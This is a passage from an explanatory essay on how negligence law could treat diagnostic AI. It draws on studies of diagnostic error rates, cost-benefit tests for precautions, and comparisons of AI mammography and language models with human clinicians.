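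The last proposal is the strongest, because a doctor who must use a system and cannot check its inputs has little control over its mistakes. The general shield is harder to accept. A doctor can use a product "as intended" and still approve an answer that a competent doctor would have recognised as wrong, which is negligent under the ordinary rules. Patients would also need to be sure of recovering damages from somebody else, and the widow's case in Alabama shows how difficult a claim against a software company can be.

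Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor these systems once they are in use, since the systems are too opaque for a hospital to find the flaws. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, has asked the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, not to impose extra monitoring without regard to a product's risk. In the mammogram case, the hospital and the developer each have information the other needs. The hospital is more likely to learn which women came back with cancer, while the developer can compare results from every hospital that uses its system. If the hospital never reported the missed cancers, or the developer never asked about them, the woman can complain about that conduct without having to explain how the software reached its answer.

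## Separating errors that care would have prevented from those it would not

To win, the woman has to identify something the hospital or the developer should have done differently and that would probably have changed her result. Researchers have asked much the same question about doctors for decades, measuring how often doctors are wrong and sorting the errors by cause. Their aim was to make medicine safer rather than to settle lawsuits, so a court that uses their numbers has to check what each one measures.

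### How often doctors are wrong

In the 1940s the radiologist L. Henry Garland compared readings of abnormal X-ray films with the consensus of a group of experts and found that about a third of the readings were wrong. Waite, Grigorian and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, report that the error rate on abnormal images has stayed near that level since, but that only about 4% of all readings in a typical practice are wrong. The second rate is lower because a typical practice reads many normal images. For example, if 12 of every 100 images show something abnormal and radiologists miss it in a third of those, they make four errors, which is 33% of the abnormal images and 4% of all images.

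The same goes for the hospital's AI system. At the middle threshold, it missed 10% of all the cancers, but those misses affected only 0.06% of the women screened. If false alarms count as errors too, it was wrong about 5% of the women. The 0.06% shouldn't be compared with Garland's 33%, because the two figures measure different things.

Radiologists also disagree with one another and with their own earlier readings. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, describes an experiment at Massachusetts General Hospital in which three experienced radiologists reread 60 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis without seeing the original reports, half of which they had written themselves. They differed in a major way from their colleagues' reports 26% of the time and from their own 32% of the time. Brady prefers the word "discrepancy" for many such cases, since conscientious readers can reasonably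 differ. One radiologist's testimony that she would have flagged the woman's scan therefore proves little about what radiologists in general would have done.

Outside radiology, the usual estimate is that about 5% of American adults, or 12 million people, experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care each year. Singh, Meyer and Thomas (2014), in *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care*, based it mainly on 212,165 primary care visits by 81,483 patients. They could not read every record, so they used software to find two kinds of suspicious visit, and reviewers read samples of each kind and of the remaining visits.

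- Where an unplanned hospital stay followed within 14 days, the reviewers found errors in 20.9% of the visits they read.
- Where the patient made an unscheduled return visit within 14 days, they found errors in 5.4%.
- Among the remaining visits, they found errors in 2.1%.

Scaling this up to all the visits gave about 5,126 errors, or 6.3% of the patients. The national figure of 5.08% allows for adults who see no doctor in a given year and adds a little for two cancers.

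That figure is much less precise than it looks. About 80% of the 5,126 errors are extrapolated from 13 that the reviewers found in 614 records of the unsuspicious visits, so each of those 13 stands for about 316 errors in the total. The rate also depends on the denominator, and the same 5,126 errors are only 2.4% of visits. Singh and colleagues think the true rate is higher than their estimate, partly because their software could not detect many slow or uncommon diseases.

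Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues (2021) reviewed 2,057 randomly chosen consultations with general practitioners in England and found errors in 89, or 4.3% (*Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*). Two general practitioners read each record separately, then discussed any case in which either suspected an error. Before discussion, at least one reviewer suspected an error in 207 consultations, but both did in only 35. Even after discussion, both reviewers rated 40 of the 89 errors as no more than "possible".

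Hospital figures range more widely. Axios' *Patients are hurt by diagnostic errors more often than you think* (2024) reports that a study of 29 American academic medical centres found errors in about 23% of patients who had died or been moved to intensive care. The study covered only these patients, and a researcher quoted in the announcement from Brigham and Women's Hospital said it did not show how common errors are in hospitals overall.

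Dalal and colleagues came closer to an overall rate in a study at one hospital in Boston. They reviewed 675 of 9,147 cases, including extra cases from high-risk groups, and weighted the results to represent all general medical inpatients. According to Newman-Toker's summary in *Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?* (2025), 7.2% of patients suffered a harmful diagnostic error and 1.1% suffered severe harm. The reviewers judged about 85% of the harmful errors preventable.

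Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) report a newer and higher figure in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*. They found errors in 52 of 347 general medical inpatients (15%), taken in random order from five Swiss hospitals. If only harmful errors count, as in Boston, the Swiss rate falls to 12%. The two reviewers independently agreed on an error in just 18 patients, and the team identified most of the other errors by discussing cases on which the reviewers had disagreed.

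### Why the rates differ so much

Some of the variation in error rates comes from differences in patients' diseases and symptoms. Newman-Toker reports that emergency departments misdiagnose stroke about 11 times as often as heart attack, and strokes that cause dizziness about 14 times as often as strokes that cause weakness. A court can learn very little about any one patient from a rate that combines all of these.

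The measured error rate also depends on how error is defined. In studies of delayed cancer diagnosis, more than half the patients may have experienced an error if a delay of less than a month counts, but fewer than 10% if only delays of more than six months count. For lung cancer, Singh and colleagues defined an error as a failure to act within seven days of a documented warning sign, such as an abnormal chest X-ray. By that definition, 127 of 587 patients (21.6%) experienced an error. As a share of all adults, the same finding is 0.013% a year.

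Researchers also find more errors when they look harder. Newman-Toker notes that, at the same two hospitals, studies that followed emergency patients over time and telephoned them found 18 times as many harmful diagnostic events as a review of selected records did. A court should therefore be wary of low error rates from a hospital that doesn't follow up with the patients it clears. Most studies also omit or badly undercount false positives, which is a serious gap for screening, where they far outnumber missed cancers.

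Some definitions ignore conduct. The influential American report *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (National Academies, 2015) defines diagnostic error as the failure to establish "an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's health problem(s)" or to communicate it to the patient. That definition suits the report's aim of describing errors as patients experience them, but it does not help in deciding breach, because it would cover almost every missed diagnosis over which a patient sues. The Swiss paper *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis* measures only differences between two diagnoses, on the ground that "error" is too difficult to operationalise.

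So there is no general human error rate to which a court could hold an AI system. A court needs a way to tell which errors somebody could have prevented, and two classifications from this research can help.

### No-fault, system and cognitive errors

Mark Graber and colleagues studied 100 diagnostic errors by specialists in internal medicine for *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005). They found the cases through autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports, then read the records and interviewed the doctors where they could. Ninety of the patients suffered injury, and 33 of those died. Graber's team sorted the causes into three groups:

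- No-fault errors come from things outside the control of the doctor and the health system, such as a disease with very unusual symptoms or a patient who gives misleading information.
- System errors come from the organisation and its equipment, for example when a department has no procedure for passing on test results.
- Cognitive errors come from a doctor's own perception, reasoning or knowledge. The most common cause was premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis and no longer considering reasonable alternatives.

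Seven cases involved only no-fault causes. Of the other 93, 19 involved system factors alone, 28 involved cognitive factors alone, and 46 involved both. These 93 cases had an average of nearly six contributing factors each, and lack of knowledge was seldom one of them.

Graber's figures do not show that 93% of diagnostic errors are somebody's fault. The cases came to light through an autopsy, a quality review or a colleague, so they are not a random sample of errors. More importantly, a careful doctor can make a cognitive error, and the clearest examples are in radiology. Brady reports that in 60–80% of radiologists' errors, the radiologist did not notice an abnormality that was visible in retrospect. He also quotes a Wisconsin appeals court, which held that a radiologist can follow every proper procedure and still overlook something, because "radiologists simply cannot detect all abnormalities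 on all x-rays". Such an error is preventable in the sense that somebody else might have caught it, but it is not negligent.

Giard (2010), in *When is the practice of pathology malpractice?*, applies Graber's categories to lawsuits and reaches a similar view. A diagnosis can be wrong even when the laboratory processed the tissue sample perfectly and the pathologist thought carefully about it. A patient can also get the right diagnosis after someone may have been careless. The National Academies describe a near miss in which a radiologist reports nothing significant on a chest X-ray, but the patient's own doctor looks at the image and sees something that needs following up. A court therefore can't infer the quality of the work from whether the diagnosis was right.

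The group of no-fault errors also changes over time. Newman-Toker points out that hospitals now miss only 1–2% of heart attacks, after years of effort on new tests, chest pain protocols and financial incentives. He argues that if a change in practice reduces deaths from misdiagnosis, researchers should conclude that those deaths were preventable. This is good advice for health policy, but a court applying it has to consider when each improvement became available, because a test introduced in 2026 does not show that a hospital was careless in 2024.

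The third category, cognitive errors, is harder to apply to software. An AI system doesn't get distracted or attached to a diagnosis, so for legal purposes there is little point in looking for cognitive errors in the system itself. People at the developer and the hospital do make them. A developer's engineers might see a good average result and stop looking for groups of patients on whom the system does badly, which is the same error, premature closure, that doctors make. For AI, the useful part of Graber's scheme is therefore the distinction between errors that nobody could reasonably have prevented and errors that some person or organisation could have.

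### Missed opportunities

The patient-safety researcher Hardeep Singh, who led the American outpatient study, counts a diagnostic error only where there was a missed opportunity, meaning that "something different could have been done to make the correct diagnosis earlier", as the National Academies quote him. He requires evidence that someone did the wrong thing, or failed to do the right thing, at that point. The outpatient study therefore excluded diseases with atypical symptoms and reasonable decisions to watch and wait.

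Researchers apply the idea with a questionnaire called the Safer Dx Instrument. *Accuracy of the Safer Dx Instrument to Identify Diagnostic Errors* sets out its criteria, which treat diagnosis as a process that develops over time and recognize that a doctor, a care team, the system or the patient may have missed the opportunity. In the version that Marx and colleagues used, reviewers read each record in chronological order and rated 13 statements from 1 to 7. A score of 5 or more on the last statement, about whether there had been a missed opportunity, counted as an error.

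This is the closest that medical research comes to the legal idea of breach, because it depends on the information available at the time. But it is a looser test, because a reviewer can find a missed opportunity whenever a different choice was open and the evidence pointed towards it. Under *Bolam*, a doctor is not in breach if a responsible body of doctors would have made the same choice. Two trained doctors working from the same record also often disagree about whether there was an opportunity at all, so one expert's confident opinion should not carry much weight.

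A radiologist's main opportunity to find a cancer is while reading the scan. In the mammogram case, the software cleared the scan alone and nobody made a decision about this particular woman at that point, so a court has to look at earlier and later dates. Suppose, for illustration, that the hospital installs new scanners in March, the woman has her mammogram in April, and in June the developer warns customers that the system scores cancers too low on images from those scanners. In April the hospital knew only that its equipment had changed, so the complaint about that month is that it had not retested the system. By June it knew of a specific fault and still had her scan. It could have run every scan stored since March through a corrected version of the software, and it might have found her cancer about a year before she found the lump.

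Hospitals can rarely recheck old scans with human readers, because having radiologists reread thousands of them is slow and expensive. Rerunning software is usually cheap, so a hospital that learns of a fault and corrects the system only for future patients may commit a second breach, separate from the original fault.

### Causes of error in an AI system

The table applies both classifications to seven common causes of AI error. The facts in the middle column are invented variations on the mammogram case.

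| Cause | What might have happened | Who could have prevented it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable input | The woman moved and the image blurred. | The hospital, by checking image quality and repeating the scan. The developer, by making the software reject blurred images. |
| Rare presentation | Her tumour was of a rare type that barely shows on X-rays. | Perhaps nobody, unless the developer could have obtained enough examples at a reasonable cost. |
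| Unrepresentative training data | The developer trained the system on few scans of dense breasts. | The developer, by collecting more of them or reporting results for dense breasts separately. The hospital, by comparing its own patients with those in the developer's tests. |
| Changed equipment | The hospital bought new scanners after it had tested the system. | The hospital, by testing again. The developer, by listing the scanners on which it had tested the system. |
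| Badly set threshold | The hospital kept the factory setting without looking at its effects. | The hospital, by trying several settings on past scans. The developer, by justifying the setting it supplied. |
| Known fault left uncorrected | The developer knew that skin markers could hide tumours from the software. | The developer, by warning hospitals and sending a correction. The hospital, by installing it promptly. |
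| Misuse | The hospital used the screening system on women who already had a lump. | The hospital, by restricting its use. The developer, by stating clearly what the system is not for. |

Only the missed rare tumour is close to a pure no-fault error. The blur in an image is often bad luck, but the all-clear that followed was preventable, because someone could have noticed that the image was unreadable. A system that scores such an image instead of referring it to a person hides the problem from everyone who could fix it.

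Developers will often want to blame an error on a rare presentation when the cause was unrepresentative training data. The test is whether such cases are rare among patients or only in the training set. Dense breasts are common among women who attend screening, so if the training set has few scans of them, the cause is how the developer collected its data. A tumour type that occurs in one in 50,000 women is scarce everywhere, and a developer might need records from several countries to gather a few dozen examples. It could still tell hospitals that it had hardly tested the system on such tumours.

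Misuse has a close precedent in pathology. Giard discusses the case of a 35-year-old woman who saw her doctor about bleeding. A cervical smear gave a reassuring result, but eight months later a biopsy showed cancer. Giard explains that cervical smears miss too many cancers to rule out disease in a woman with symptoms. Their purpose is to select which healthy-seeming women need more tests. Whether or not the laboratory misread the slide, the smear was the wrong test to rely on. Similarly, a mammogram system that misses one cancer in ten may be acceptable for screening women without symptoms but unsuitable for deciding that a woman with a lump can go home.

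Claimants have the easiest case when the developer knew about the fault. When a radiologist overlooks a tumour through a moment's inattention, the lapse is little guide to how they will read the next scan, but a software fault will keep producing errors in similar cases until somebody corrects it. Each reported miss that fits a pattern therefore strengthens the case for acting, and a developer is much more exposed to a claim after the tenth such report than after the first.

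As in Graber's cases, the causes often combine. New scanners might produce slightly different images that lead the system to score every cancer lower, so that some fall below a threshold they would previously have passed. Retesting, a lower threshold or a warning from the developer would each have prevented the resulting misses. Neither the hospital nor the developer should have a defence just because the other could also have prevented the error. A court can find both in breach and divide the damages between them.

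Finding a preventable cause does not show that it affected this woman. Suppose the new scanners doubled the number of missed cancers from 6 to 12 in every 10,000 women. Six of those 12 cancers would have been missed anyway, so on the statistics alone there is an even chance that hers was one of them. That falls just short of proof on the balance of probabilities, which she needs to win her claim. With software, though, there may be direct evidence, because its reading, unlike a radiologist's, can be repeated with one thing changed. An expert can run her scan through a corrected version of the system, or through the same version at a different threshold, and see whether it flags the cancer.

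### When a precaution is worth its cost

That someone could have prevented an error does not mean that they should have. A hospital could have three radiologists read every scan after the software, and a developer could spend ten years collecting rare tumours. American lawyers often analyse such choices with a formula from Judge Learned Hand, who had earlier decided the case of the tugs without radios. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man who should have been looking after it was ashore. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability that the barge would break away (*P*), the gravity of the resulting injury (*L*, for loss), and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if

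*B* < *P* × *L*.

Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so the right comparison is between the cost of a precaution and the expected harm that it prevents.

Take an invented example in which the hospital can pay for a local check before it lets the system clear scans alone. Specialists would run the system on several thousand of the hospital's own past scans, for which the outcomes are known, at a cost of $150,000. There is a 10% chance that something about the hospital's scanners would cause the system to miss 40 extra cancers, and each missed cancer does harm worth $100,000. The expected harm without a check is

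10% × 40 × $100,000 = $400,000.

The check finds nine in ten such faults, so it prevents an expected $360,000 of harm. That is more than twice its cost, so a hospital that skips it is in breach under Hand's test.

Now suppose the woman's lawyer argues that the hospital should have paid for a second check of the same kind. After the first check, there is only a 1% chance that an undetected fault remains, which is an expected harm of $40,000. If the second check finds nine in ten of the remaining faults, it prevents $36,000 of expected harm for another $150,000, so the hospital need not pay for it. The second check would probably prevent even less, because repeating the same method on similar scans tends to miss the same faults. A different precaution, such as having radiologists reread a sample of the all-clears, might be better value.

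The formula also explains why the causes in the table deserve different treatment. Installing a free correction costs the hospital almost nothing, so care requires it even if the fault is rare. Collecting thousands of scans of a very rare tumour costs a great deal and might help only a handful of women. A precaution can also do harm, which counts toward *B*. If the lawyer proposes a lower threshold, *B* has to include the extra false alarms and biopsies as well as the radiologists' time.

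### How far to trust the arithmetic

A court may not need an exact dollar value for the harm done by a missed cancer. Nobody knows that value. Some missed cancers make no difference to treatment, while others kill. The first check prevents an expected 3.6 missed cancers (10% × 40 × 90%), so it is worth its cost if the average missed cancer does at least $42,000 of harm. A court is very unlikely to put the figure lower than that.

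The conclusion about the second check is much less secure. The check prevents 0.36 missed cancers, so it would be required if each missed cancer did about $417,000 or more of harm. US federal agencies commonly value preventing one death at over $10 million. At that value, a delay that raises a woman's risk of dying by five percentage points does at least $500,000 of harm, and the second check becomes required, provided that it finds nine in ten of the remaining faults. A defendant who relies on the formula to excuse an omitted precaution should therefore have to show that the result holds under reasonable changes in the dollar value assigned to the harm.

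The price put on a harm can also be unfair. Courts calculate damages partly from lost earnings, so a price based on past awards would be lower for a missed cancer in a retired woman than for the same cancer in a banker. A hospital that used those prices would take more care with patients who earn more. Whoever decides what precautions are due should put the same price on the same medical harm, no matter who suffers it.

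Even with equal prices, adding up costs and benefits hides who bears them. The hospital pays for the check, and the women bear the risk if it skips the check. The total also depends on the number of patients. A hospital one-tenth the size would expect 4 extra missed cancers instead of 40, and the same $150,000 check would save only $36,000. By this test, the smaller hospital would not have to run the check, even though each woman there faces the same risk as at the larger one.

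One answer is to ask who could take the precaution most cheaply. If ten small hospitals use the same scanners, a single $150,000 check by the developer could protect all of their patients and save $360,000. The duty to check then falls more naturally on the developer, and each hospital's duty is to ask whether the developer has done it. This works only for faults that the hospitals share. Each hospital is still responsible for its own faults, such as a badly adjusted scanner, and a small hospital that cannot afford to look for them should perhaps keep a radiologist on every scan.

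Not every judge accepts that the cost of precautions can excuse a risk. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball flew out of a ground and hit a woman in the road. The House of Lords held that the club was not negligent, because balls so rarely went that far. But Lord Reid said that he would not take the difficulty of precautions into account, and that if a club cannot play on a ground without creating a substantial risk, it should not play there. On that view, the hospital could not defend a substantial risk of missed cancers by pointing to the price of a check. It would have to reduce the risk or go back to radiologists. But radiologists miss cancers too, so a court that ignores the drawbacks of a precaution can overlook the patients it would harm.

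The probability is the hardest number to find. Nobody can observe a 10% chance that a hospital's scanners will confuse the software, and the estimate might come from a few earlier installations or from an engineer's guess. But a court may not need the exact figure. With the other figures fixed, the hospital should pay for the first check if the chance of a fault is above about 4.2%, so honest estimates that run from 5% to 20% all lead to the same answer. If they run from 1% to 10%, the formula does not settle the matter, and a judge has to decide how much uncertainty a hospital may impose on its patients.

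The risk should be judged by the estimate a reasonable hospital would have made before the harm, because a fault looks likelier once it has injured someone. But a hospital should not benefit from having made no estimate. If the developer had installed the system at 50 other hospitals and found scanner faults at five of them, the hospital could have learned of the 10% risk by asking.

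## Comparing the system with human performance

The hospital's natural defence is that its software misses fewer cancers than radiologists do. To weigh that defence, a court needs to know which radiologists the software was compared with and how the misses were counted. The choice of comparator (the person, team or system against which an AI system's errors are measured) can by itself determine whether the AI system compares favourably.

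*ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that one commercial mammography system outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists on scans from nine earlier studies. So the system did better than the typical radiologist in the group but worse than dozens of the others. A hospital promoting the system and a patient's lawyer challenging it could both truthfully cite this result.

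### Whom to compare it with

The average practitioner's performance is the easiest benchmark to measure, and it suits a health ministry that wants to know whether patients as a whole would be better off with the system. But it fits negligence law badly. Since *Hunter v Hanley*, courts have accepted that a doctor can be worse than average without being negligent. The average also includes careless readings, for which the radiologist would be liable, so matching it is weak evidence that a system meets the standard of care.

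The law already judges a radiologist against the standard of a competent specialist. But competence describes how someone handled a particular scan, and no study reports a miss rate for "competent radiologists taking ordinary care". A court that wants to compare the system with a competent specialist therefore has to show the scan to experts.

Requiring an AI system to match the best practitioner would be a perverse legal minimum, because it would exclude a system that outperforms 90% of radiologists and leave most patients with less accurate readings. One argument for it is that software can be copied, so every hospital could install a program as good as the country's best radiologist, who can't read every scan.

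The most realistic alternative to AI alone is often a person working with AI, because a hospital that buys the software could also keep a radiologist. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) cites a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases, in which groups of AI models beat 85% of the doctors. Groups that mixed doctors and models did better still, because doctors and models made different mistakes. But giving a doctor the software does not guarantee that result. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for physicians without it and 92% for the model alone.

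Comparing a system with its best available rival matters mainly when a hospital is choosing what to buy or whether to upgrade. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of one mammography product. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, against 87.1% for the older one. On interval cancers, which surface between screenings, the two versions did about equally well (44.5% and 45.0%). A hospital whose radiologists read every scan gains little from the upgrade, because they already find the screen-detected cancers, but one that lets the software clear scans alone could gain much more, because it could otherwise miss some of them.

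The best comparator for deciding breach is what the hospital could have done instead, because negligence concerns the failure to take an available precaution. In the mammogram case, the hospital could have kept using radiologists without the software, or it could have combined the two. The usual number of radiologists also matters. Two normally read each mammogram in Sweden, while a large Korean study took place in a programme with one, and software that matches one reader may perform worse than two. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools three prospective studies of AI in screening but advises against using the pooled figure, partly because the studies addressed different questions.

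### What makes a comparison fair

The software and the people should judge the same cases, or cases divided between them at random, under real conditions. The research summarised in *ESR Essentials* found AI clearly ahead in reader studies, where radiologists interpret a prepared set of scans. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen scan with cancer gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen healthy one, which was 0.87 for AI and 0.81 for radiologists. AI did only about as well as radiologists when compared with their original readings of women who came for screening one after another. One likely reason for the difference is that radiologists in a reader study lack the patient's history and know that nobody's health depends on their answer. A hospital deciding whether to replace its own radiologists should give more weight to the comparison with original readings.

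The software and the radiologist must also be judged against the same independent evidence of who had cancer. This is difficult in screening because a woman usually has a biopsy only if a radiologist recalls her. If the software flags a scan and the radiologist does not, the study may count a real cancer as the software's false alarm. Short follow-up favours whichever of the two cleared the scan, because a slow-growing cancer will not yet have been found.

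Software that matches radiologists overall may still do worse for some groups of patients, so evaluators have to break down the results by age, breast density and anything else that might affect the reading. Errors also differ in severity. A missed invasive tumour matters more than a missed lesion that might never have spread, and either matters more than an unnecessary recall.

### What happens when software clears the scans

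*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) examines almost exactly the arrangement in the running case. The researchers used 114,229 screening mammograms taken at one American institution from 2006 to 2023. Radiologists had read every scan, and doctors confirmed cancer within 12 months in 864 cases. The researchers scored the scans with Mirai, an open-source model that estimates a woman's risk of cancer over the next year, and simulated what would have happened if scans scoring at or below a threshold had never reached a radiologist.

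At a threshold of 0.20, the software ruled out 85,220 scans, about 75% of the total, including those of 223 women with cancer, for a gross false omission rate of 0.26%. Radiologists had missed 82 of these cancers in ordinary practice, so removing the radiologist added 141 missed cancers, or 0.17% of the scans ruled out. Bernstein and colleagues call this 0.17% the net rate.

The software passed 29,009 scans to the radiologists, including 66 with cancers that radiologists had originally missed. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists might now catch some of these, because they would have fewer scans to read and a higher proportion would show cancer. If radiologists caught 30%, or about 20, the net loss would fall from 141 to 121 cancers, or 0.14%. Bernstein and colleagues call the 30% hypothetical and say that nobody knows the true share. They also warn that radiologists might recall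 more healthy women for the same reasons.

The table compares these results with those for a more cautious threshold of 0.05. The last three rows are calculated from the counts in the paper.

| Measure | Threshold 0.20 | Threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Scans no radiologist would read | 85,220 (75%) | 41,127 (36%) |
| Cancers among them (gross) | 223 (0.26%) | 49 (0.12%) |
| Of those, cancers radiologists had caught (net) | 141 (0.17%) | 30 (0.07%) |
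| Net loss if radiologists catch 30% of their earlier misses | 121 (0.14%) | 9 fewer missed than before |
| All cancers missed, without that credit (148 with radiologists alone) | 289 | 178 |
| False recalls avoided | 5,803 | 2,444 |
| False recalls avoided per extra missed cancer, without the credit | 41 | 81 |

Bernstein and colleagues' arithmetic is correct apart from two slips. They report no extra missed cancers at the cautious threshold, but their counts give about nine fewer than before (30 minus 38.7), so the true break-even point is slightly above 0.05. A key to their detailed results also mislabels the numerators of the gross and net rates, although the rates follow the definitions.

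Opposing lawyers could cite accurate figures from these results to support very different accounts. The claimant's lawyer would say that missed cancers nearly doubled, from 148 to 289. This is the better guide to harm because it counts what the whole process missed before and after the change. The hospital's lawyer would say that more than 99.7% of the software's all-clears at the 0.20 threshold were right. But so few women have cancer that clearing every woman without looking at her scan would have been right 99.2% of the time.

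Of the 104,337 women whom radiologists alone sent home, 148 (0.14%) had cancer. This rate should be compared with the software's gross rate of 0.26%, because both count all misses. The software's adjusted rate at the 0.20 threshold is also 0.14%, but it counts only the extra misses, so the matching figures do not mean that the software equals the radiologists.

The comparison should cover all 864 cancers, of which the software would have missed 223 and radiologists missed 148. Counting only the scans that the software ruled out exaggerates the difference, because those scans include all 223 cancers the software missed but only 82 of the 148 that radiologists missed.

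The right verdict also depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. In an earlier example, one doctor thought a miss was 50 times as bad and another thought it was 20 times as bad. At the 0.20 threshold, the hospital avoids 41 false recalls for each extra missed cancer, so if only these two harms counted, the first doctor would reject the arrangement and the second would accept it. At the 0.05 threshold, the hospital avoids 81 false recalls for each extra missed cancer, and both doctors would accept. Saving radiologists' time would be a further benefit, especially where women wait months for a result.

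At the 0.20 threshold, the new process would miss 75 more cancers than the old one even if radiologists caught all 66 of the cancers they had previously missed. At 0.05, they would need to catch about 23% of their earlier misses for the new process to match the old one. A hospital that chose the 0.05 threshold because it assumed radiologists would catch 30%, and never tested that assumption, would have trouble showing that it had weighed the risks as *Bolitho* requires.

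The study is not a completely fair comparison. The software saw only ordinary two-dimensional images, while radiologists also had three-dimensional ones for some women. The study does not break down its results by age or breast density, and its main figures treat all cancers alike. It also has a 12-month limit, so it would have counted the woman in the running case, who found her lump 14 months after her letter, as a healthy woman whom the software had rightly cleared. Bernstein and colleagues offer their numbers to illustrate a method and recommend no threshold. A hospital could use the method on its own scans, and would have a weak defence if it replaced its radiologists without doing this or something similar.

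### The Swedish trial

The best evidence for AI in breast screening comes from a trial in which radiologists still read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI assigned each mammogram to one radiologist or two and helped them detect cancers.

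Their main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which here included cancers diagnosed within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening, so the woman with the lump would have counted. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial does not establish a reduction. It does show that AI-supported screening was "non-inferior", because the researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper limit of the interval was an 18% increase.

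Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Specificity, the share of healthy women it correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity rose across age groups and breast densities. It also rose for invasive cancers, but not for cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue.

Most of the rise in sensitivity came from finding extra cancers at screening rather than from a fall in interval cancers. Sánchez gives the detection rates as 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Screening with AI therefore found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Some of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced after the two years, and some might never have harmed the woman. As Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused trouble).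 There were fewer invasive interval cancers with AI (75 against 89), which is encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues present that difference as descriptive only.

The trial gives little support to the hospital in the running case, because at least one radiologist read every Swedish scan, whereas this hospital removed the radiologist altogether. The woman's lawyer could even use the trial to argue that keeping a radiologist was a precaution the hospital omitted, since the Swedish programme did so and still cut its screen-reading workload by 44%.

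The hospital would do better to cite ScreenTrustCAD, another prospective trial. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone detected 98% as many cancers as the standard reading (confidence interval 93% to 104%), which met the trial's test for non-inferiority. That supports the idea that a good system can stand in for radiologists, but a hospital would still need to check that its own system, threshold and patients give similar results.

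### Language models and physicians

Language models raise the same problems of comparison in general diagnosis. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2026) tested OpenAI's o1 on a range of diagnostic tasks, including one that used 76 real emergency department cases. Reviewers judged how close each diagnosis was to the right answer without knowing whether it came from the model or a physician. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) reports that at triage, when the least information was available, o1 was right or nearly right in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for the physicians.

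The study's strengths were that it blinded the reviewers and gave everyone the same cases. But the gap between o1 and the better human score was only nine patients, and a handful of physicians cannot represent a profession. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, adds in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to list possible diagnoses as a second opinion, without making decisions in real time or managing a patient. The model worked from text alone, whereas an emergency doctor also sees how ill the patient looks. However, OpenAI has released several stronger models since o1, so the result probably understates what current systems can do on the same task.

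*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a language model built into the medical record. Clinical officers provide much of Kenya's primary care and are not physicians, but hold a three-year diploma. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinical officers had the model and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinical officers did not.

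The raw failure rate was slightly lower without the model, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The officers who had the model wrote better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that the model had attached to its most serious alerts and judged 4.2% of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers fully followed only about a fifth of the advice, and the panel thought that most of their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

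Brodeur and colleagues measured the quality of answers, while Agweyu and colleagues measured the health of patients, which is closer to what a court cares about. A developer that relies on results about answer quality should have to explain why they would carry over to patients' health.

### Careful drivers and average drivers

The comparator is clearer for driving because Parliament has chosen it. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That standard is higher than average human performance, which includes the crashes of drivers who were drunk, asleep or looking at their phones.

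Waymo runs driverless taxis in American cities. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, published by Fortune in November 2026, reported that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, and that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. To match that, careful drivers would have to be in less than a fifth as many injury crashes as the drivers in Waymo's comparison, over the same distance. Perhaps some are, but that is a demanding rate, and on this evidence Waymo may well meet even the British standard.

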